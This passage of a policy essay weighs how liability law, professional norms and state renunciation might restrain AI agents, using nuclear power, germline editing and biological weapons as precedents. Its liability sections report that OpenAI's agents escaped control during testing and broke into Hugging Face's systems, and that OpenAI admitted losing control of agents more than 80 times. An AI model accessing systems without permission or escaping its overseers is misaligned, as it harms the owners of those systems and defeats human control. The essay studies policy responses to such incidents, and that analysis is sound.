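*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), also by Galasso and Luo, found the opposite effect on innovation. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that its CT scanner had given 206 patients up to eight times the intended dose of radiation. Reports of similar accidents followed. Patents and new products in radiation imaging then increased relative to those for other devices, particularly for technology that lowers or monitors the dose. The study measures the overall effect of public fear, so it can't separate the effect of the lawsuits. Hospitals had begun to ask for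 safer machines, and manufacturers could profit from selling them.

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found a pattern across American manufacturing that fits both cases. Companies with low or moderate liability costs spent more on developing products as those costs rose, but at very high levels they spent less. A company redesigns its product when it can see how to reduce the risk and expects to stay in business, and it leaves the market when neither is true.

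### The cap that helped nuclear power

American nuclear power began with the opposite policy, a limit on liability. In 1957 private insurers would cover at most $60 million of damage per reactor. A government study that year estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Companies would not build reactors on those terms, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act required owners to buy the private cover and added $500 million of government money. It capped everyone's liability for one accident at the total, $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage in the government's worst case.

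Opponents challenged the cap, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. The Court accepted a lower court's finding that the company in the case would probably not have completed its reactors without the Act.

Owners now insure each reactor for $500 million and must contribute to a shared fund after a larger accident, for a total of about $16 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the liability cap was worth only about $600,000 a year to each reactor, because severe accidents are unlikely. Earlier economists had estimated tens of millions. Even if the low figure is right, the cap removed a small chance of ruin, which may matter more to a lender or shareholder than the average cost.

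Japan built dozens of reactors under a law that put no limit on the owner's liability. After the Fukushima accident, Tokyo Electric faced compensation claims of several trillion yen, far more than it could pay, so the government financed the payments and took control of the company. Because the company could lose no more than its assets, unlimited liability had deterred it no more than liability capped at the value of those assets would have.

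### Who is liable for an AI agent now

When an AI agent harms someone, the obvious defendants are the company that developed the model, the business that deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds the cloud provider and notes that open models make liability even harder to divide. If a business builds an agent on a model that anyone can download, the original developer may not know the agent exists.

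Deployers are the easiest to sue. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case shows that companies can owe damages even for systems that only give information.

Developers are harder to hold liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps remain in the law on agents, especially for model developers. A developer's contracts usually limit what its customers can claim, and a stranger harmed by an agent has no contract to sue under. The stranger could sue for negligence, but American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses between parties with no contract. A product liability claim is also possible, though courts have long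 disagreed about whether software is a product.

Criminal law is a poor fit too. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, advised against bringing such a charge under the present law. No employee of OpenAI or Anthropic had asked an agent to break into anything. The attorney Elimu Kajunju replied that only the first company to have such an accident could plead ignorance, because after several, a developer knows what its agents can do.

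Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

California has closed part of the gap. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new right to sue, so the injured person must still prove the rest of the case. Srinivasan (2026) points out that the law is written for a simple chain from developer to deployer to user. If agents from several companies act together, it may be impossible to tell whose agent caused the harm, so Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records that would identify it.

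### The suits against OpenAI

The first major test concerns agents that breached Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. LASST cites the new state law to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents.

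LASST wants a court order, rather than money, that would forbid OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The order would let OpenAI keep developing agents, but if one escaped again, the company could be in contempt of court, which would give it a strong reason to contain them. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", though it accepts that the breach was serious.

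California brought its own case on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. California wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and a fine of $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. They would be much larger if the court counted every person whom OpenAI had misled, and surrendering profits could cost the company even more. OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has.

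Part of the case against OpenAI comes from its own admissions. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, warns that the threat of damages can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of advanced AI, which outsiders often can't discover. A rival that keeps fewer records than OpenAI, for example, might be harder to sue. Ramakrishnan therefore considers liability alone inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers look for dangers.

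### The Senate hearing and the Hawley-Murphy bill

On 30 September, the day after LASST sued, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, argued that an agent is a product and that anyone who makes one recklessly should pay for the damage it causes. Sam Altman of OpenAI declined an invitation to attend.

The main legal witness was Paul Ohm of Georgetown University. He told senators that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the breach, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it. Ohm thought existing laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices could already support civil suits. But he expected years of confusing decisions, and he asked Congress to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

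Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Senator Joni Ernst thought China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let uncontrolled agents loose in its economy.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), published on the Taiwanese news site yam, describes the terms. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could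 bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

For developers, this is close to a negligence rule. A company that took reasonable precautions would owe nothing under the bill if a break-in happened anyway, so it could keep selling autonomous agents. The bill would also do little about harm other than hacking, such as a mistaken payment. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would go further, making developers pay even when they had taken reasonable care.

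The criminal penalties could matter more than the civil ones. Insurance can cover a company's damages, but not a prison sentence for its chief executive. Prison also remains a threat when the damage exceeds the company's assets. But prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and they seldom charge executives over accidents. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

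The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. This policy depends on lawsuits succeeding, but Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law must change before lawsuits can be relied on to control the worst risks.

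### What insurers will cover

Insurers set prices using records of past losses, and AI agents have a short record. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the legal scholar Anat Lior gives two more reasons insurers are uneasy: negligence depends on what a company could have foreseen, which is hard to determine with AI, and it can be hard to prove that a particular human decision led to the harm. The same faulty model may also serve thousands of customers, so the claims could all arrive together.

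Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to apply them yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, made generative AI exclusions available for general business policies.

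These exclusions generally apply to what an AI system produces, whether or not the system acts without approval. A company with such a policy can't regain coverage by replacing an agent with a chatbot, so the exclusions raise the cost of both paths, C_A and C_B.

Specialist policies distinguish more carefully. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, combines insurance with a technical standard and regular tests. A customer that limits what its agents can do and has people approve risky steps should be easier to insure. If large buyers begin to demand certification to this standard, it could spread without legislation. But an insurer of agents would not want them to disappear, because it would lose its customers.

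### The position in the European Union

A new EU product liability directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect or the causal link. It can also order the manufacturer to hand over evidence. The manufacturer remains responsible for updates within its control, which suits AI systems that change after the sale.

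The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim under it, so a European company in Hugging Face's position could not. Neither could someone whose agent made a bad purchase, because the loss would be purely financial. Those claims depend on each country's own law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make AI negligence cases easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

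European law will therefore make it easier to sue over a dangerous robot than over an office agent. The law also applies to non-agentic systems such as chatbots, and a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice may be as defective as an agent that does something harmful.

### When supervision becomes the cheaper choice

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much the size of the payment matters. A company uses an AI agent for 100,000 tasks a year. Leaving the agent unsupervised saves $8 a task, or $800,000 a year, but leads to two accidents that a person checking its work would have prevented. If H is the harm from each accident and s is the share of it that the company pays, supervision is cheaper when

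2 × s × H > $800,000

If the company pays for all the harm, s is 1 and the threshold is $400,000 an accident. If it pays only a quarter, because victims don't sue or can't prove their case, the threshold rises to $1.6 million.

| Harm from each accident | Company pays all of it | Company pays a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Unsupervised | Unsupervised |
| $1 million | Supervised | Unsupervised |
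| $2 million | Supervised | Supervised |

In the middle row, the company still leaves the agent unsupervised, which saves it $800,000 a year but causes accidents that cost society $2 million a year. With insurance at a flat premium, the company would leave the agent unsupervised however much harm it caused. An insurer could correct this by charging more than $800,000 a year extra for an unsupervised agent.

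The company could also use a non-agentic system that only advises an employee. Suppose the supervised agent saves $500,000 a year more than the adviser but causes one more accident every two years. Under strict liability, the company switches to the adviser when H exceeds $1 million per accident, because the added liability, which averages half of H a year, is then greater than the savings. Under negligence, it may never switch, because supervising the agent counts as reasonable care and the company owes nothing for the remaining accidents.

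Advisers cause accidents too, when people follow bad advice. If the adviser caused one every four years, the switch would be worthwhile only if each accident did more than $2 million of harm. If the company paid for a quarter of the harm, that threshold would be $8 million.

### Whether liability favours non-agentic systems

Liability will probably lead companies to supervise and insure the agents they use for most office work. Most of the proposals and lawsuits of 2026 depend on whether a company had reasonable safeguards, and adding those costs much less than giving up agents. But supervision can be a formality. What happened to Uber's safety driver suggests that a company might put a person in charge of hundreds of agents mainly so that someone else takes the blame. A court would have to examine whether that person had the time and information to stop a mistake.

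Strict liability could do more where one accident costs millions and an AI that only advises is nearly as useful as one that acts, such as in controlling a power grid. Ohm's proposal covers roughly these cases. Damages helped shrink the asbestos industry, whose customers could turn to other materials. American consumption fell from about 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 15,000 in 2000, even though a court struck down most of a federal ban in 1991. Lawsuits bankrupted dozens of companies over those years, but tighter workplace rules and public fear also reduced demand.

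Liability has the least effect on the largest possible harms. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil points out that nobody could collect damages after a disaster that killed a million people, because neither the company nor its insurer could pay. He proposes that courts add punitive damages to smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose a system's risk of causing such a disaster amounts to $50 million in expected harm, and the system has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that exposes the danger. An extra award of $500 million after the smaller accident would make the developer face the full expected cost in advance. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so they would probably need new legislation to award them in this way.

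Weil wants liability to be the centre of AI policy, but accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that it does not solve public good problems. Liability can make a developer pay for harm to others, but won't make it fund safety research that benefits every company.

Congress might also limit the industry's liability, as it did for reactors in 1957, vaccines in 1986, light aircraft in 1994 and implant materials in 1998. It acted each time because companies had left the market or threatened to stay out. It did not protect the asbestos industry in this way. AI agents already have millions of users and the support of an administration that worries about losing to China. If damages became high enough to make developers abandon agents, they would have a strong case for a cap on damages.

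## Scientists' norms backed by law: editing the human germline

A profession can discourage dangerous work before it begins, whereas lawsuits usually follow harm. Biologists have done this with germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo, egg or sperm that descendants can inherit. The only known births of gene-edited babies came from the experiments of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced his work in 2018 and later went to prison. The norm held largely because governments backed it with law and few people had much to gain by breaking it. AI researchers have no comparable norm against building agents. Biologists enforce theirs through grants, journals and licences, which the companies that employ AI researchers don't need.

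### Treating a patient and changing descendants

Most medical gene editing alters somatic cells, the body's non-reproductive cells. Doctors change some of a patient's blood or liver cells, for example, but the patient's children do not inherit the change. In 2023 American regulators approved the first such treatment to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The treatment is for sickle cell disease.

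A single injection into an embryo could in principle correct every cell of the future body. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that this might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while gene therapies routinely cost millions per patient. But the child would carry any mistake for life and could pass it on.

Editing errors are hard to detect because CRISPR may edit some of an embryo's cells and not others, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If 10% of the cells carried a harmful error and the clinic tested five at random, the test would have a 59% chance (0.9^5) of missing it. Newer versions of CRISPR cause fewer errors, but doctors still can't check the cells they leave in the embryo.

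Scientists also edit embryos purely for research, without starting a pregnancy. Many supporters of the norm want that research to continue.

### The pause before Asilomar

Biologists had restrained themselves before. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Scientists appear to have complied, though no law required them to.

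In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed rules in 1976, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. The NIH relaxed the rules over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

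The pause therefore redirected the research to safer methods. It was fairly easy to keep, because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell. The rules did not bind private companies, although many followed them voluntarily. One of these companies, Genentech, used the technique to make human insulin, which American regulators approved in 1982.

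### The 2015 summit

In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China reported the first editing of human embryos. The embryos had a defect that prevented them from developing into babies, but the experiment still divided scientists. A less prominent journal published the paper after *Nature* and *Science* rejected it, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025).

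That December, the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg, chaired the organising committee, and Berg was a member. The committee's statement, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), endorsed laboratory research but called it "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use until scientists had resolved the problems of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* reports that Baltimore made clear the committee had chosen not to use the words "ban" or "moratorium".

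Other organisations also issued statements on germline editing. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, examined 61 ethics statements from a period of about three years. Some countries also had laws much older than CRISPR. A 1997 Council of Europe convention, for example, barred its parties from allowing genetic changes intended to pass to descendants.

The United States relied on control of federal money. In the 1990s Congress began prohibiting federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, though private money could still pay for it in many states. In December 2015 Congress added a paragraph to its annual spending law that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that involves edited embryos. Trials need the FDA's permission, so this effectively bans trials of this kind. Congress has to renew the paragraph every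 year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, but the full committee put it back.

### How He Jiankui got past the controls

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable CCR5 in their embryos, a gene for a protein that the virus commonly uses to enter cells. The medical case was weak, because clinics could already prevent infection by separating sperm from the fluid that carries the virus. A third edited baby was born later.

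Five controls could have stopped the experiment, and none did.

| Control | How it restrains a scientist | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Public agencies refuse grants | He Jiankui raised the money himself, according to Chinese investigators |
| Ethics review | A committee must approve the work | He Jiankui's team used forged approval documents |
| Journals | Editors reject the paper, so the work earns no credit | He Jiankui announced the births in online videos |
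| Medical licences | Only qualified people may treat patients | The three people convicted had no certification to practise medicine |
| Criminal law | Offenders go to prison | No Chinese law specifically made the experiment a crime |

China had prohibited such births in ethics guidelines since 2003, but the Library of Congress (2018) found that they contained no penalties. Rules on fertility treatment allowed a fine on the institution of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300). Prosecutors used the existing crime of illegal medical practice. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). Two colleagues from medical institutions received shorter sentences.

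China then wrote the norm into law. Since March 2021, anyone who illegally implants an edited human embryo has faced up to seven years in prison. In *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, Li (2026) still sees weaknesses, because the evidence is highly technical and hard to collect, and several agencies share responsibility for oversight. Foong (2025) reports in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that He Jiankui has left prison and resumed gene-editing research without government support.

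The controls work better on scientists who operate openly. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Zou and colleagues report that he did not get official approval and has not gone ahead. A licensing system can stop scientists who ask for permission, but deterring those willing to forge it requires the threat of prison.

### The 2019 call for a moratorium and national laws

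In March 2019, Lander, Baylis and 16 other scientists and ethicists published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. They asked each country to pledge not to allow pregnancies involving heritable edits for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, examined the case openly and found broad agreement among its citizens. They preferred voluntary pledges to a treaty. The signatories included inventors of CRISPR tools, and four had served on the 12-member committee that avoided the word "moratorium" in 2015.

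Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He Jiankui, who acted in secret and against a clear scientific consensus. This is a good objection to relying on another statement, but a pledge by governments could also lead to laws, inspections and penalties, which China lacked at the time.

Many countries already had rules. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

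| Policy in the 96 countries | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibits it | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibits it, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permits it | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear or silent | 21 | 62 |

The two columns show that governments widely prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos but mostly don't prohibit editing embryos in the laboratory. The survey counted guidelines as well as laws, so a prohibition may carry no more punishment than China's did in 2018. Some of the wording has also softened. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved edited pregnancies from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

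### Few laboratories and few patients

The norm has been easy to uphold so far. Editing an embryo for pregnancy takes expertise in both gene editing and fertility treatment, and the field is small. Zou and colleagues cite a count of just over ten papers on editing human embryos in the five years after Huang's experiment. The people who could do the work mostly knew one another and needed the approval of the same institutions.

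Germline editing also had few potential patients. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have a clinic screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing offers more only when every embryo would inherit the disease, as when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Researchers estimated in 2019 that, across 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit, according to Undark. The number could be larger elsewhere, with perhaps 200 couples in India certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

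In terms of the developer's choice, V_A was small. A scientist who edited an embryo risked a career for a treatment that almost nobody could buy. AI Impacts raises a similar doubt about its own cases of restraint, such as the near-absence of experiments on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Society might have gained trillions of dollars, but it is unclear who could have collected the money, so the temptation to go ahead may have been weaker than it looked.

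Enhancement could make the market far larger. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, argued that editing embryos to prevent disease had little benefit, and that people in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing could produce them, because intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing. But investors may fund a company on the chance that the experts are wrong.

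### The start-ups of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 three organisations that represent scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists ways to enforce it, including stronger laws, no money or academic credit for those who go ahead without approval, and limits on access to equipment and materials. The call has no legal force. The organisations also have a commercial reason to support a moratorium, which makes this part of the norm sturdier. Their members sell or develop treatments for somatic cells, and if one company caused a scandal over edited babies, it could damage trust in all gene editing.

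Start-ups still pursued germline editing. In the summer of 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her new company, Manhattan Project, would openly try to create gene-edited babies. The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethics oversight. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin was testing its technology on cells by late September.

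Another company, Preventive, says it is still determining whether embryo editing can be safe. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. Berry estimated that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. In June 2025, Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, thought the technology would be ready in three to five years. The three organisations behind the moratorium said the necessary research would take much more than a decade.

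Companies no longer need public grants because they have private investors, and they can attract more investors without publishing in a journal. They still need a fertility clinic and, in the United States, the FDA's permission. They may also need a licence for their tools. The Broad Institute, a private research institute in Massachusetts that licenses two of the most precise forms of CRISPR, told Undark that its written licences prohibit germline use. It can therefore refuse companies permission to use these tools on the germline, though its patents may be hard to enforce against a clinic overseas.

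Scientists can also withhold respectability. In April 2026 the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, hosted a debate between Tie and a Harvard law professor. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* criticises the institute for lending her credibility, and quotes Tie boasting that early start-ups don't usually get such invitations. A norm can weaken quickly once prominent people stop shunning the work. AI Impacts notes that after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on research into cooling the planet, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years.

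### AI researchers and autonomous agents

AI researchers have used Asilomar as a model. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from advanced technology, brought researchers to the same conference centre, where they drew up 23 principles. One was that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, which permits agents if someone has chosen to use them.

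The most direct call for a norm against agents came from inside Hugging Face, more than a year before OpenAI's models broke into the company. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues argued that the more control people give AI systems, the more risk they face. They ranked AI systems by autonomy and objected to the highest level, at which a system can write and run its own code without human constraints, but accepted that less autonomous agents could be useful. Their view did not become a professional norm, and Hugging Face distributes free software for building agents.

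In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the technology would be safe. The geneticists set nearly the same two conditions in 2015, but they applied them to a single recognisable act, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Researchers don't agree on when an AI system would count as superintelligent, and a signatory could go on building today's agents without breaking the statement's terms.

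Refusals have mostly concerned particular uses. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that it said contained similar limits. Anthropic continued to sell agents to other customers.

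Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over that agreement. She thought surveillance and lethal force without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got. Other departures that year had little to do with autonomy. Mrinank Sharma left a safety post at Anthropic in February with a letter saying the world was in peril from several connected crises, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT. None of the three asked colleagues to stop building agents.

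The researchers in these cases have strong consciences, but a norm also has to have consequences for the people who break it. He Jiankui's university dismissed him within two months of the announcement. In AI, the objectors have given up their jobs, while colleagues who build more capable agents gain money and prestige.

A company can also drop a norm it adopted under pressure from its staff. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a military contract, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It withdrew the promise in February 2025.

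### Work that needs no grant or journal

The five controls on He Jiankui barely apply to an AI company. It raises money from investors and customers, so a public funder can't discourage agents by refusing a grant. It can announce results on its own website or keep them secret. Ethics boards review research on human subjects, and testing an agent on a company's own servers usually involves no human subjects. Programmers don't need a licence to practise, and building an agent is not in itself a crime.

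The companies do need skilled staff, who could refuse to do the work. Suppose an embryo-editing project needs five specialists and only 50 people in the world have the skills. At least 46 of them must refuse to stop it. If an advanced AI model needs 200 researchers and 10,000 are qualified, at least 9,801 must refuse. Nearly everyone has to refuse in both cases, but 46 people who meet at the same conferences can agree to do so more easily than thousands who work for competing firms. Even if the AI researchers refused, programmers elsewhere could build agents on models that are already available.

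Timing also makes the task harder. Berg's letter appeared when recombinant DNA was a new laboratory technique, and the 2015 summit took place before anyone had tried to produce an edited baby. AI Impacts doubts that researchers could now make AI taboo, because so many have already invested their careers in it. The same is increasingly true of agents, which provide a growing share of the companies' sales.

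A norm could do more if it supported a law. AI Impacts argues that norms in medicine and nuclear power are strong because people regard breaking the regulations as villainous, while the regulations define what is allowed. The law has to be clear enough for colleagues to notice a violation. Implanting an edited embryo is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Employees could more easily recognise and report a breach of a narrower rule, such as a requirement that a person approve every payment an agent makes.

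## Renunciation by states: biological weapons

Professional norms do little to restrain a government that runs its own secret laboratories, but a government can itself decide to give up a technology. The United States did so with biological weapons in November 1969, ending a working programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to make the same promise. The Soviet Union later joined a treaty against these weapons and secretly broke it on a huge scale, yet the United States never went back to making them. Its officials thought the weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear missiles, and it is much harder to dismiss AI agents as having little use.

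### What the United States had built by 1969

The US programme began in 1942. According to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, in *Bioterror*, about 3,500 people worked at its research centre in Maryland, later called Fort Detrick, by the end of the Second World War. A factory in Arkansas began production in 1954. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Pentagon drew up plans to make Cuba's defenders ill if American troops invaded. In 1968 the military ran a major series of tests on animals at sea in the South Pacific. By then the United States had about 100,000 biological munitions, some of them filled only with simulated agents. The stockpile was not especially large, because the factories could produce more when needed.

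In PBS's *Plague war*, Meselson says the US government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on biological weapons, which was still very little compared with the cost of nuclear weapons. But Fort Detrick struggled to find anyone in the armed forces who wanted its weapons. In an interview with Statecraft, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson says this was because a commander has to know what a weapon will do to decide how many aircraft to send, and nobody knew what most biological weapons would do.

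### A scandal about chemical weapons

The public turned against the programme because of events involving chemical weapons, which poison people rather than infecting them. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Utah after an aircraft tested a nerve agent at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground. Meselson told senators, in testimony published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, that the flocks had been grazing an average of 30 miles from the test area. In July 1969 nerve gas leaked at an American base on Okinawa and exposed more than 20 people. American forces were also widely criticised for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

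In 1967 Matthew Meselson helped write a letter asking President Johnson to review policy on chemical and biological weapons. About 5,000 scientists signed it, according to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018).

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) traces the official review to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who requested it on 30 April 1969 because he expected the criticism to grow. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review four weeks later. No one had studied the whole biological programme for more than fifteen years.

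### The case against a cheap weapon

Meselson had worked out his main argument in 1963, as a summer consultant to the government's new arms control agency. A colonel showed him around Fort Detrick and told him that biological weapons would be cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop making them. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he said when he recalled the visit for Statecraft. He thought the United States was safer when few countries could afford strategic weapons, yet it was paying to develop one that many could afford.

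In his Senate testimony, he also argued on military grounds that a biological attack would leave a nuclear power's missiles undamaged and give it days to fire them, so the attacker would face full retaliation. Between nuclear powers he considered the weapons "useless and foolish". Small or poor countries without nuclear weapons could gain more from them, so the United States was developing something that would help its potential enemies more than itself.

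Meselson also had unusual access to the White House. He and Kissinger had eaten lunch in the same building at Harvard, and they ran into each other at Boston airport after Nixon had chosen Kissinger for the job. Kissinger asked what he should do about Meselson's subject, and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and Kissinger later told him that it had greatly impressed the president. Meselson gave this account at the age of 94, and it is hard to check because neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

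### The options before Nixon

In late October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council summarised the review in a top-secret paper for senior officials.

| Option | Staff's assessment | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full range of biological weapons | Unacceptable political cost, with no military advantage to make up for it | Possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services |
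| Keep only weapons meant to incapacitate | High political cost; perhaps useful if the United States struck first against a poorly equipped enemy | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep offensive and defensive research | High political cost; doubtful military use | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep defensive research only | A very limited programme would be enough | Every agency except the Joint Chiefs |

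Time's *Defense* reported that the military argued the United States had to match Soviet capabilities. The staff thought that retaliating with disease would take too long and probably achieve nothing. They also admitted that intelligence about other countries' biological weapons was very limited, so Nixon gave up the weapons without knowing much about what the Soviet Union had.

### The statement of 25 November 1969

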